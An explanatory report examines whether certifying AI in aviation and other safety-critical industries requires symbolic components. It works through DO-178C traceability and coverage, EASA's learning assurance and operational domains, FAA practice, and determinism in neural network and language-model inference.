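# Certification of AI in safety-critical industries and the case for symbolic components

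## The argument from certification and the terms it uses

Certification is a finding by an authority, or a documented demonstration under its rules, that a product meets its safety requirements. Airliners need it before they carry passengers, and cars and medical devices have their own versions. For most of its history, it has dealt with machines that engineers designed part by part and software that programmers wrote line by line. Manufacturers now want to use trained neural networks in these products, to find a runway in a camera image or a pedestrian in the road, but nobody writes down in advance how such a network will behave. Some engineers and AI researchers conclude that a trained model cannot be approved on its own, and that certifiable AI must therefore contain symbolic parts, meaning explicit rules, logic or equations that people can read.

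### How severity sets the rigour

Civil aviation has the most explicit rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for each aircraft design. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the airworthiness regulations, and the FAA decides whether it does. The FAA's guidance document for airliner manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one accepted way to show this for an aircraft's systems. The manufacturer lists the failure conditions (the ways a system could endanger the flight) and judges how bad each would be, which determines how rare it has to be.

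The worst class, catastrophic, covers failure conditions that would cause more than one death, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours, so at the permitted rate a given catastrophic condition would occur 0.09 times on average across the whole fleet, and most likely never.

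This kind of calculation suits parts that wear out or break at measurable rates. Software goes wrong because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, which are present from the first flight, rather than through wear or breakage. The FAA therefore treats errors separately from failures. In a simple system, inspection and exhaustive testing can find the errors. In a complex one, either nobody can list all the states the system may enter or there would be too many tests to run, so the manufacturer uses development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The FAA expects more of this work when a malfunction could have worse effects, and a component's assurance level is the resulting grade of rigour.

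Aircraft software levels run from A to E. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets out what each level requires. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), DO-178C is an acceptable way to get software approved, though not the only one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching document. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, level A software must meet 71 objectives, level D software 26 and level E software none. The table shows the FAA's severity classes beside these levels.

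| Severity of the failure condition | Effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; physical distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
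| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls as an example of level A, braking systems of level B and flight management systems of level C. Rules for cars and medical devices grade risk differently, but they also require stronger evidence when the consequences are worse.

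### Learned and symbolic components

A car with automatic emergency braking can contain a component of each kind. The learned component is the pedestrian detector, a neural network that locates people in camera images. Developers train it on many labelled images, using an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels well. No line of the finished program describes a pedestrian, so an engineer who wants to know why the detector missed someone on a bicycle can inspect only those numbers.

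The symbolic component is the rule that determines when the car brakes. In simplified form, it divides the distance to the obstacle by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and applies the brakes if that time is under 1.5 seconds. With a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time is 2 seconds and the car does not brake. At 15 metres per second, it is 1.33 seconds and the car brakes. Anyone can read this rule and work out what it will do at a distance and speed that nobody has tested.

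In such a car, the rule acts on whatever the detector reports. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) therefore want a detector to supply the evidence behind a label such as "pedestrian", an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which the prediction holds, so that downstream components do not treat an uncertain prediction as certain.

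"Symbolic" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people switch between them. The broadest includes ordinary hand-written control code. An autopilot's control law and the braking rule are both symbolic in this sense, because their behaviour follows from equations and conditions that a person wrote. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) sets out design principles for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and it allows the symbolic part to be "any computer program". Aviation authorities have been approving symbolic systems for decades under that definition.

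A rule-based monitor or fallback is also hand-written code, but it is used to supervise a more complex controller. The monitor checks whether the controller's proposed action may go ahead, and the fallback is a simpler controller that takes over when it may not. For example, if a neural network drives the car and the braking rule is used only to overrule the network when the time to collision gets too short, the same code becomes a monitor, with full braking as the fallback.

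AI researchers often use "symbolic AI" to mean something more ambitious, a reasoning engine that draws inferences from a knowledge base of facts and general rules. The knowledge base is often a knowledge graph, which records entities and the relations between them under an ontology (a scheme of types and constraints). For example, a car's knowledge base might state that children may be near a stopped school bus and that a car must slow down wherever children may be near. When the detector reports a stopped school bus, the engine combines these statements and concludes that the car must slow down, although nobody wrote a rule about speed and school buses. An ontology can also rule out conclusions. Chiatti and colleagues describe learned models that predict new links in a knowledge graph; a symbolic check then removes any that break the ontology's constraints.

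The evidence needed for certification differs greatly among these meanings. A reviewer can check every case of the braking rule in an afternoon, but a reasoning engine with thousands of facts is a large, complicated program whose conclusions depend on what people put into its knowledge base. Approval of a monitor therefore gives a regulator very little evidence about a reasoning engine.

### The four premises

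The argument from certification runs as follows.

1. Certification requires traceability and deterministic behaviour.
2. Learned models cannot show these to the degree demanded.
3. Symbolic components can.
4. A symbolic component in the right place lets the whole system qualify.

Therefore certifiable AI needs symbolic components.

Traceability, in premise 1, is a documented link in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and tests that fulfil it. The requirement to brake below 1.5 seconds leads to a paragraph of the design, then to a line of code, then to tests at, for example, 1.4 and 1.6 seconds. Every line of code must also trace back to a requirement, which exposes code that serves none. Determinism means that the same input and internal state always give the same output, so a test gives the same result when repeated. It differs from predictability, which means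 that people can know from a specification or a proof how the system will behave on untested inputs. Writers on this subject often say "deterministic" when they mean predictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) connects the two demands of premise 1 on the grounds that DO-178C's two-way traceability assumes that a given input always produces the same output, and that this output falls either inside or outside the specified behaviour.

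The requirement that the detector find pedestrians at 50 metres illustrates premise 2. Developers turn it into a set of training images and then into millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to that requirement in particular. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes CoDANN II, a European study of design assurance for neural networks, which calls the link from requirements to implementation in machine learning "statistical rather than deterministic". An FAA research plan on certifying AI says that current practice relies on low-level traceability and repeatable testing, and judges this "not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies". The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* adds that conventional techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. Neither FAA document concludes that the remedy has to be symbolic.

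Chiatti and colleagues grant that researchers can prove properties of neural networks mathematically, but point out that the guarantees often rest on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that the computation needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its depth and width.

Rules like the braking rule support premise 3 because each line has a readable purpose. But neurosymbolic authors sometimes use "traceability" in a different sense. Guo and colleagues define it as the capacity to log the chain of reasoning behind a particular decision. *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (Ly, Richards and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where researchers compared ordinary neural networks with hybrids that first recognise an aircraft's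 attributes and then assign its type from an explicit mapping. The hybrids were slightly less accurate, at 89.7% against 92.1% on one set of images and 91.1% against 92.5% on another, but the researchers could trace a wrong answer back to the attribute that the model had misread. That helps an investigator after a mistake, whereas an aviation auditor asks for a link from requirement to code that exists before the first flight.

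Under premise 4, the detector stays in place, but the burden of evidence falls on another part of the system. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The learned part proposes actions, and a separate mechanism checks the conditions under which it may act on the physical world. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineering system with a similar division, in which learned models make proposals while symbolic rules and validated physics determine the decision.

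The strongest advocates of this argument work on neurosymbolic AI. Chiatti and colleagues, a group of academic and industrial researchers that includes one from Lockheed Martin, write that "symbolic approaches to assurances will remain essential". They base this on a theoretical result that the geometric structure that lets networks generalise also makes interference, forgetting and false recall inevitable. Guo and colleagues call the neurosymbolic design "a structural necessity". In *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility*, a survey of AI for air taxis and similar aircraft, Acharya, Sharifi and colleagues (2025) argue that the FAA could establish a certifiable framework by adopting neurosymbolic AI, though they concede that the hybrids need new verification methods. Zheng and colleagues are more cautious. They regard full verification of general-purpose models as technically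 remote and want engineers to put explicit boundaries around such models instead.

Because the conclusion uses the word "needs", the argument must show that symbolic components are the only way to certification. Premises 3 and 4, if true, show only that they offer one way. Premises 1 and 2 must therefore rule out every other way, and premise 1 must describe what certification requires in principle, not just what current standards require.

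### Two practical routes and a rival view

Engineers who accept some version of the argument have two main ways to act on it. One is runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a complex controller during operation and switches to a verified fallback before the system becomes unsafe. A fallback is verified when proof or exhaustive checking shows that it keeps the system safe under stated assumptions. In Zheng and colleagues' account, the fallback might brake a car in an emergency or hold a drone in a safe hover, and it can be much less capable than the controller it replaces.

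The other route restricts what the learned component may do. A manufacturer can give it a job whose failure would be minor, which lowers the assurance level from A to D and reduces the required evidence. The manufacturer can also narrow the operational design domain, the declared conditions under which the system is meant to work, for instance to certain roads in daylight, or freeze the model before release. The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and calls for different assurance methods for each. It also advises starting with lower-risk applications and extending the methods as experience grows.

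The rival view is that regulators can certify learned models directly, using new kinds of evidence. EASA calls such evidence learning assurance, and it covers the adequacy of the data, the training and the resulting model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certification, and cites aviation's one-in-a-billion figure as proof that regulators can set numerical thresholds for very complex systems. However, the FAA applies that figure to failure conditions and addresses software errors through development assurance, so the figure is a less direct precedent than it appears.

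The most developed example is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), from GE Aerospace research for the FAA. The paper describes a hypothetical aircraft with cameras on its nose and both wings. After touchdown, neural networks use the images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its angle to that line, and the autopilot steers accordingly. The paper assumes level A, the most demanding level, after earlier work tried the method on a level D case. It then gives a structured argument that the system has three "Overarching Properties". Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people actually want. Correctness means that the product meets its specification under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product not required by the specification does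 no unacceptable harm. None of these definitions includes traceability from requirement to line of code.

The system is hypothetical, the researchers say the method needs further work, and their report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. But the FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as the basis for another way to approve software that existing standards cannot cover. The FAA's guidance allows alternatives, since it treats DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one.

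## Traceability in aircraft software and its substitute for trained models

Premise 1 requires traceability and determinism. Aviation has worked out traceability in more detail than any other industry. To show what traceability achieves, this section follows one requirement through DO-178C, first for conventional software and then for a neural network.

### One requirement, from cockpit to test

Suppose the designers of an invented airliner want a low-fuel warning. Their system requirements include the sentence "The flight crew shall receive a warning when either wing tank holds less than 800 kilograms of fuel in flight." The software team turns this into a high-level requirement, which describes what the software must do but not how: show FUEL LOW whenever the aircraft is airborne and the left or right quantity is below 800. Low-level requirements follow. In DO-178C these are requirements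 from which a programmer can write source code without any further information, so they name the input variables, the units, how often the function runs and the exact condition. The programmer then writes a line such as:

`warn = airborne and (left < 800 or right < 800)`

At every step the team records the links in both directions.

During trials the warning flickers because fuel sloshes in a turn and the reading briefly dips below 800. The designers add a requirement that the reading stay low for five seconds before the warning appears. No higher-level requirement includes a delay, so this is a derived requirement under DO-178C, and the team has to pass it to the safety engineers, who decide whether a five-second delay is acceptable. If a programmer had instead added the delay only in the code, it would not have traced to any requirement, and a reviewer should have caught it.

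The testers write test cases from the requirements. Some cases use ordinary values, such as 790 kilograms in the left tank in flight, and others use abnormal ones, such as a broken sensor that reports a negative quantity. The testers don't write tests from the code, since such tests would tend to confirm whatever the programmer had written, including any mistakes.

### What structural coverage measures

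The team then runs the tests and records which parts of the code they exercise, a step called structural coverage analysis. If no test reaches a part of the code, the testers may have overlooked a case, a requirement may be missing, the code may serve no purpose, or it may belong to a configuration this aircraft doesn't use. Coverage analysis therefore checks the tests and the requirements, but full coverage doesn't show that the code is correct.

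DO-178C uses three grades of it. Statement coverage means that the tests run every statement at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision in the code comes out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) goes inside the decision, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The warning has three conditions, and four tests are enough:

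| Test | Airborne | Left tank low | Right tank low | Warning expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 alone gives statement coverage. Tests 1 and 3 together give decision coverage. All four tests together give MC/DC. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is airborne, tests 1 and 3 only in the left tank, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right tank, and the outcome changes within each pair. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

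Suppose the programmer copied the left-tank condition and forgot to change it, so the code checks the left tank twice and never checks the right tank. If the testers also forgot the right tank, tests 1 and 3 would pass with full decision coverage. The MC/DC analysis would show that no test demonstrates the right tank's effect, so the team would add test 4. The warning would fail to appear in that test, exposing the mistake.

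The rigour expected increases with the assurance level. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author of the work checks it.

| Level | Links the team must keep | Structural coverage | Objectives (with independence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | System requirements, high-level requirements and their tests | None | 26 (2) |
| C | Also low-level requirements, source code and their tests | Statements, and how components pass data and control to each other | 62 (5) |
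| B | As for C | Also decisions | 69 (18) |
| A | As for C, plus a check of any machine code that the compiler added without a counterpart in the source | Also MC/DC | 71 (30) |

At level D, the traceability links stop at the high-level requirements, and the authority treats everything below them more or less as a closed box. Only levels A to C require a chain from requirement to line of code, though premise 1 of the argument from certification treats that chain as what certification requires.

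### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A real aircraft calculates its fuel quantity from probes that measure the height of the fuel at several points in the tank. These heights change as the aircraft pitches and rolls, so a conventional program works out the quantity using tables of the tank's shape. Suppose the manufacturer replaces that program with a small neural network that estimates the quantity from the probe heights, pitch, roll and temperature, using 5,000 weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The line of code that triggers the warning stays the same.

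Testers can still check the network against a high-level requirement, such as that its estimate be within 50 kilograms of the true quantity. Traceability fails at the next level. Nobody can write low-level requirements for the 5,000 weights, because no weight has a function of its own. The list of weights is the only document from which a programmer could write the network without further information, and checking the code against that list only confirms that it was copied correctly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret the weights, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would like to certify such systems.

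They also point out that a single test case can give 100% structural coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The code that runs a typical network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. Any set of probe readings runs every line of the loop, and since some neurons come out negative and others positive, its one decision goes both ways. A network with random weights would also reach 100%. The testers of the warning line learned from a gap in coverage that they had forgotten the right tank, but tests of the network will never leave such a gap, however poor they are.

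DO-178C may offer a way around the traceability problem through parameter data items, which are files of values that influence a program without being part of its code. A team may verify such a file separately from the program. Network weights seem to fit this description, but the standard attaches conditions, including that the team can verify all the behaviour that results from the values. An engineer can check each entry in a table of tank dimensions against a drawing, but has no equivalent reference for a network weight.

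In April 2021 a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published a statement of concerns about machine learning in aircraft. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the American edition, was written to assess whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems were compatible with a typical machine-learning development. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee concluded traditional development assurance wasn't sufficient on its own. Its concerns included specifications that consist of data, gaps in training data that lead to unintended behaviour, and the uncertainty that a statistical component brings into the conventional systems around it. Both EASA and the FAA have endorsed the concerns. The committee's conclusion calls for additional evidence but doesn't rule out that such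 evidence could be enough.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA has gone furthest in specifying the additional evidence. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The paper defines learning assurance as planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The model must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to inputs outside its training data and stay robust under disturbance.

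Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. In a joint report in 2020, EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean added a second V for the learning, which makes a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The team sets requirements for the learned component, collects and prepares data, chooses the type of model and the training method, trains the model, and evaluates it on data it hasn't seen. The team then converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, checks that the conversion hasn't changed the model's properties, verifies independently that the data was used correctly, and tests the component against its requirements in the usual way.

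For the fuel network, each item of data would be a set of probe readings with pitch, roll and temperature, labelled with the true fuel quantity. EASA asks the manufacturer to write requirements for this data, much as for software, covering its accuracy and resolution, the quality of the labels, and protection against corruption in storage or transmission. Traceability here means that the manufacturer should be able to follow every data set back to its source through each intermediate version and reproduce every operation along the way.

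The manufacturer divides the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set. For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the other two. If the team changes the model in response to poor test results, it may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

The data must also be complete and representative. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of operating conditions into boxes and counting the data points in each. With six bands of pitch, six of roll, nine of temperature and twenty of fuel quantity, the fuel network has 6,480 boxes, and an empty box means the data has no examples of that condition. To be representative, the data must also contain these conditions in roughly the proportions that occur in flight, which the manufacturer can check with standard statistical tests. These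 checks are manageable with four measurements but much harder with camera images, and EASA concedes that nobody can list all the possible backgrounds. MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, found that judging completeness takes case-by-case work and usually a great deal of expert judgement.

### Evidence that the model generalises

Good results on the training data prove little, because a large enough network can memorise it. What a regulator wants to know about is the generalisation gap, the difference between the error measured in development and the error to expect in operation. EASA asks applicants for a quantified bound on it, in the form of a statement that the gap is smaller than some ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. The paper gives a classic formula from statistical learning theory as an example:

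gap < √[ (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N ]

Here N is the number of training examples and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is (roughly, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way). The formula is appealing because it requires no knowledge of the particular network, but its bounds can be very loose. For a model with d of one million and a million training examples, the bound on the gap is 0.83, which guarantees almost nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. With ten billion examples, the bound falls to about 0.03. EASA acknowledges that for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

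The concept paper's alternative is a bound computed from the test set, and this bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality is the textbook example. Suppose the fuel network misses its 50-kilogram tolerance in 0.1% of 100,000 independent test cases. Then, with 99.9% confidence, its true miss rate is below about 0.7%. That figure is usable, and a manufacturer could plausibly collect a test set of that size. But the bound holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of flight conditions, and it describes an average. A network could meet it and still fail in every steep, cold descent with little fuel, if such descents are rare.

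Other objectives address this kind of local failure. The manufacturer should show that the trained model is stable over the whole range of declared conditions, so that sensor noise doesn't cause large changes in its output. It should also test the model in adverse conditions, on inputs outside the declared range, and on inputs designed to make it fail. EASA considers mathematical proof promising for this work but notes that current methods appear limited to local evaluations, which cover only the neighbourhood of particular inputs.

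EASA's nearest counterpart to structural coverage is a final check that verification is complete. As part of this check, the manufacturer confirms that it has evaluated the model's performance over all pairs of operating parameters. In terms of the boxes above, every band of pitch must appear in some test with every band of roll, every band of roll with every band of temperature, and so on. The fuel network has 564 such pairs of bands but 6,480 boxes, so a test set could satisfy the check without including a steep, cold descent with little fuel. The check still reveals gaps that coverage of the network's code does not, because it is based on flight conditions rather than lines of code.

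EASA expects developers of the program that runs the network to follow the ordinary guidance for aircraft software, with additions for issues such as memory management. On the hypothetical airliner, the line that triggers the warning and the loop that multiplies and adds would both trace to requirements as usual, and learning assurance would cover only the weights.

### Declared conditions as a stand-in

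An ordinary trace explains an output by pointing to the requirement behind it. For example, FUEL LOW appeared because the left tank held 790 kilograms and the requirement sets the limit at 800. For a trained model, EASA replaces that explanation with a description of the operating conditions. It uses the term "operational domain" for the conditions under which the whole system is meant to work, and "operational design domain" for the more detailed version for the learned component. The second usually adds parameters that matter only to the model, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera image. The manufacturer links each parameter of the component's domain to the corresponding system parameter, if there is one, so this process also produces a chain of documents.

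According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft, the agency now calls the pair of domains a "proxy" for traceability. If the fuel network reports 950 kilograms, an auditor can't trace that number back to a rule, but can establish that pitch, roll, temperature and quantity were within the declared ranges, that the training and test data covered those ranges, and how often the network met its tolerance there. These checks give the auditor grounds to trust the estimate but don't explain how the network produced it.

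The proxy's quality depends on whether the declared parameters capture whatever makes a case hard for the network. In the fuel tank, if the tank's shape and the fuel's density determine the probe readings, then pitch, roll, temperature and quantity come close to describing the problem. For a network that detects runways in camera images, a designer might declare daylight, visibility above five kilometres and a dry surface, and the network might still fail because of an unusual pattern of shadows that no parameter describes. The proxy would count that image as covered because it lies inside the declared domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points to a more practical weakness, arguing that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define the two domains and the networks that work within them, and on how to maintain the links between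 them.

### General rules in Europe, individual cases in the United States

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as top-down and the FAA's as bottom-up. EASA publishes general objectives before it approves the first products, while the FAA prefers to learn from specific applications and write broader standards afterwards. Most of the documents from both agencies are not yet binding.

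| Text | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE/EUROCAE statement of concerns | April 2021 | Industry report with no regulatory force |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published, but not definitive guidance; EASA can refer to it in individual projects |
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed specifications; comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still outstanding in September |
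| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Consultation draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding law, with obligations that phase in over time |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | 2024 | Strategy without detailed certification rules |
| FAA issue papers | One per project | Record the means of compliance that the FAA and one applicant have agreed |

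EASA's rulemaking responds to the AI Act, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, use Issue 02 as the basis and divide the work into four parts: a general framework, guidance on complying with it, and two stages of changes to the rules for individual areas of aviation. EASA describes the 2025 notice as a set of detailed specifications. A second notice is to apply them to areas such as aircraft design and air operations, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet answered the public's comments on the first.

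Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). In early December, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still offered only the proposed version for download, so Issue 02 remains the latest adopted version. Although no rule exists yet, EASA already uses its concept papers by attaching special conditions to individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it has done so with several manufacturers. The UK CAA has looked at the same approach. In *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, it judged the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning and drew on EASA's framework.

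The FAA encourages applicants to work within existing processes and settles whatever doesn't fit in an issue paper. It did so for a neural network from Collins Aerospace that advises pilots on cruising altitude. The two agencies also look at different things. EASA's objectives mostly concern how the manufacturer produced the model. The FAA has told industry that it worries about too much emphasis on development processes and wants to evaluate the model that will actually fly. In meetings with companies it has set out six characteristics for which an applicant should write requirements and supply evidence, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. Applied to the fuel network, they come to the following:

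- precision, or how closely the estimates match the quantities in the data
- behaviour, both inside the declared range of conditions and outside it
- expected error in use, as a statistical measure
- the level of confidence in the estimates, also as a number
- sensitivity, for example how far the estimate moves when one probe reading shifts by a millimetre
- completeness of the data over all valid inputs

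The lists overlap, since EASA also asks for performance and stability tests, and the FAA's last item is a requirement on data. But the two kinds of evidence can conflict. A manufacturer might document its data perfectly and still end up with a network that is erratic near an empty tank, which the FAA's sensitivity measure would be more likely to expose than a review of the process. Another network might pass every measurement because its test data came from the same faulty probe as its training data. A record of where the data came from can reveal that problem, which measurements on the finished model can't. The two authorities are trying to reconcile their approaches, and the committee behind the statement of concerns is writing a joint standard for learned components. Until they succeed, a company that sells in both Europe and the United States may have to prepare both kinds of evidence.

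### Is traceability the goal or a means?

The FAA defines development assurance as a way to gain adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. EASA's definition of learning assurance keeps that purpose and changes only the source of the errors. Neither definition mentions traceability. DO-178C requires less traceability when the consequences of failure are less severe, and at level D it no longer requires a link to code, which would be odd if that link were the point of certification. The FAA also accepts means of compliance other than DO-178C. On this evidence, traceability is one means to confidence, and premise 1 is false if it states what certification requires in principle.

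Regulators haven't abandoned traceability, however. EASA keeps a requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and adapts only the layers of design that depend on learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of its roadmap, the FAA still expects applicants to show that an AI system's decisions are traceable to requirements. Applicants can do this for the fuel network if only its function and tolerance need a documented source, but not if each weight needs one.

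A better defence of premise 1 starts from the five-second delay. Backward links expose behaviour that nobody asked for, and neither regulator's substitute does this as well. Tests over the declared conditions can find unintended behaviour by chance or by diligent search, but the manufacturer can't go through the network and establish why each piece is there. EASA relies instead on completeness checks, methods that help engineers interpret a model, and measures to contain the remaining risk, since it accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box". EASA (2026) repeated in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the behaviour of a learned system may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next.

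How much this matters depends on the assurance level. At level D, DO-178C doesn't require the piece-by-piece check even for hand-written software, so a network's inability to undergo it matters little. At levels A and B the check is a substantial part of the evidence, and EASA won't yet accept learned components there. Premise 1 therefore correctly describes current European practice for the most critical functions. But EASA's stated reasons are that the methods for meeting its hardest objectives are immature, with some unavailable, and that operating experience is short. It has said it will revisit the limit as experience grows, which it would have no reason to do if the limit came from a requirement for traceability as such.

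## Determinism and predictability in trained networks

Under premise 1, a system must show deterministic behaviour as well as traceability, and under premise 2, trained models cannot show deterministic behaviour. Whether premise 2 is right about this depends on what "deterministic" means, and engineers, regulators and critics use the word for at least four different requirements. The table applies each one to the network that estimates fuel quantity.

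| Demand | What it asks | How the fuel network could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable output | The same input and internal state always give the same output | The same probe readings give 803 kilograms on one run and 798 on the next, so the warning comes and goes |
| Bounded running time and memory | A known upper limit on both, for any input | The estimate arrives after the warning function has already run |
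| Predictable behaviour | Known behaviour on untested inputs, from a specification or proof | In a steep, cold descent that nobody tested, the network reports 950 kilograms when the tank holds 700 |
| Understandable behaviour | People can make enough sense of the output to act on it | The crew can't tell whether to trust a figure that disagrees with their fuel log |

Only repeatable output is determinism in the strict sense.

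### What a frozen network can meet

The manufacturer trains the fuel network on the ground and freezes it before delivery. For every estimate, the aircraft's computer then uses the same 5,000 weights in the same sequence of multiplications and additions, and no step involves chance. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace described this at a business aviation convention as "Same input, same output every time."

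Each estimate also takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, about 5,000 multiplications whatever the probes read, and the program can reserve all its memory before take-off. A plain network has an advantage here over a reasoning engine that searches a knowledge base, because a search may take far longer for some questions than for others. Cima and colleagues warn, however, that a recurrent network (one that feeds its results back into itself) with a variable number of outputs may not suit a hard time limit.

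Certification also calls for a worst-case execution time, the longest the program could take on its chip, which is difficult to establish for large networks. Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second can need about ten trillion operations per second. Ordinary processors with certification evidence are too slow for that. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast enough, but thousands of their units share memory under complicated schedulers, and vendors keep many of the details secret, so engineers can't easily work out the worst case. A hand-written image filter that needed as much computing would have the same problem.

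Researchers are working on predictable timing in both hardware and software. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024) describes a chip design in which the compiler schedules every access to external memory before the program runs. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) targets ordinary processors instead. The team, from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse, extended its tool for turning networks into C code so that it divides the work among several cores on a schedule computed in advance. They checked the result with a worst-case timing analysis and by experiment.

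### How repeatable output fails in practice

Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, does the same with the second 4, and ends at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a network adds long lists of large and small numbers, and parallel hardware splits each list among many cores. If the program combines the partial sums in whatever order the cores finish, the total can change from run to run.

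A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text, but it often doesn't. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the main cause is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums, which changes the result slightly because of rounding. The user can't control how busy the server is, and so can't control the batch size. The paper also showed that the usual explanation, that parallel processors add numbers in whatever order they arrive, is mostly wrong, because the calculations in a typical language model don't work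 that way.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds and the standard version took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported a smaller average slowdown of about 34%.

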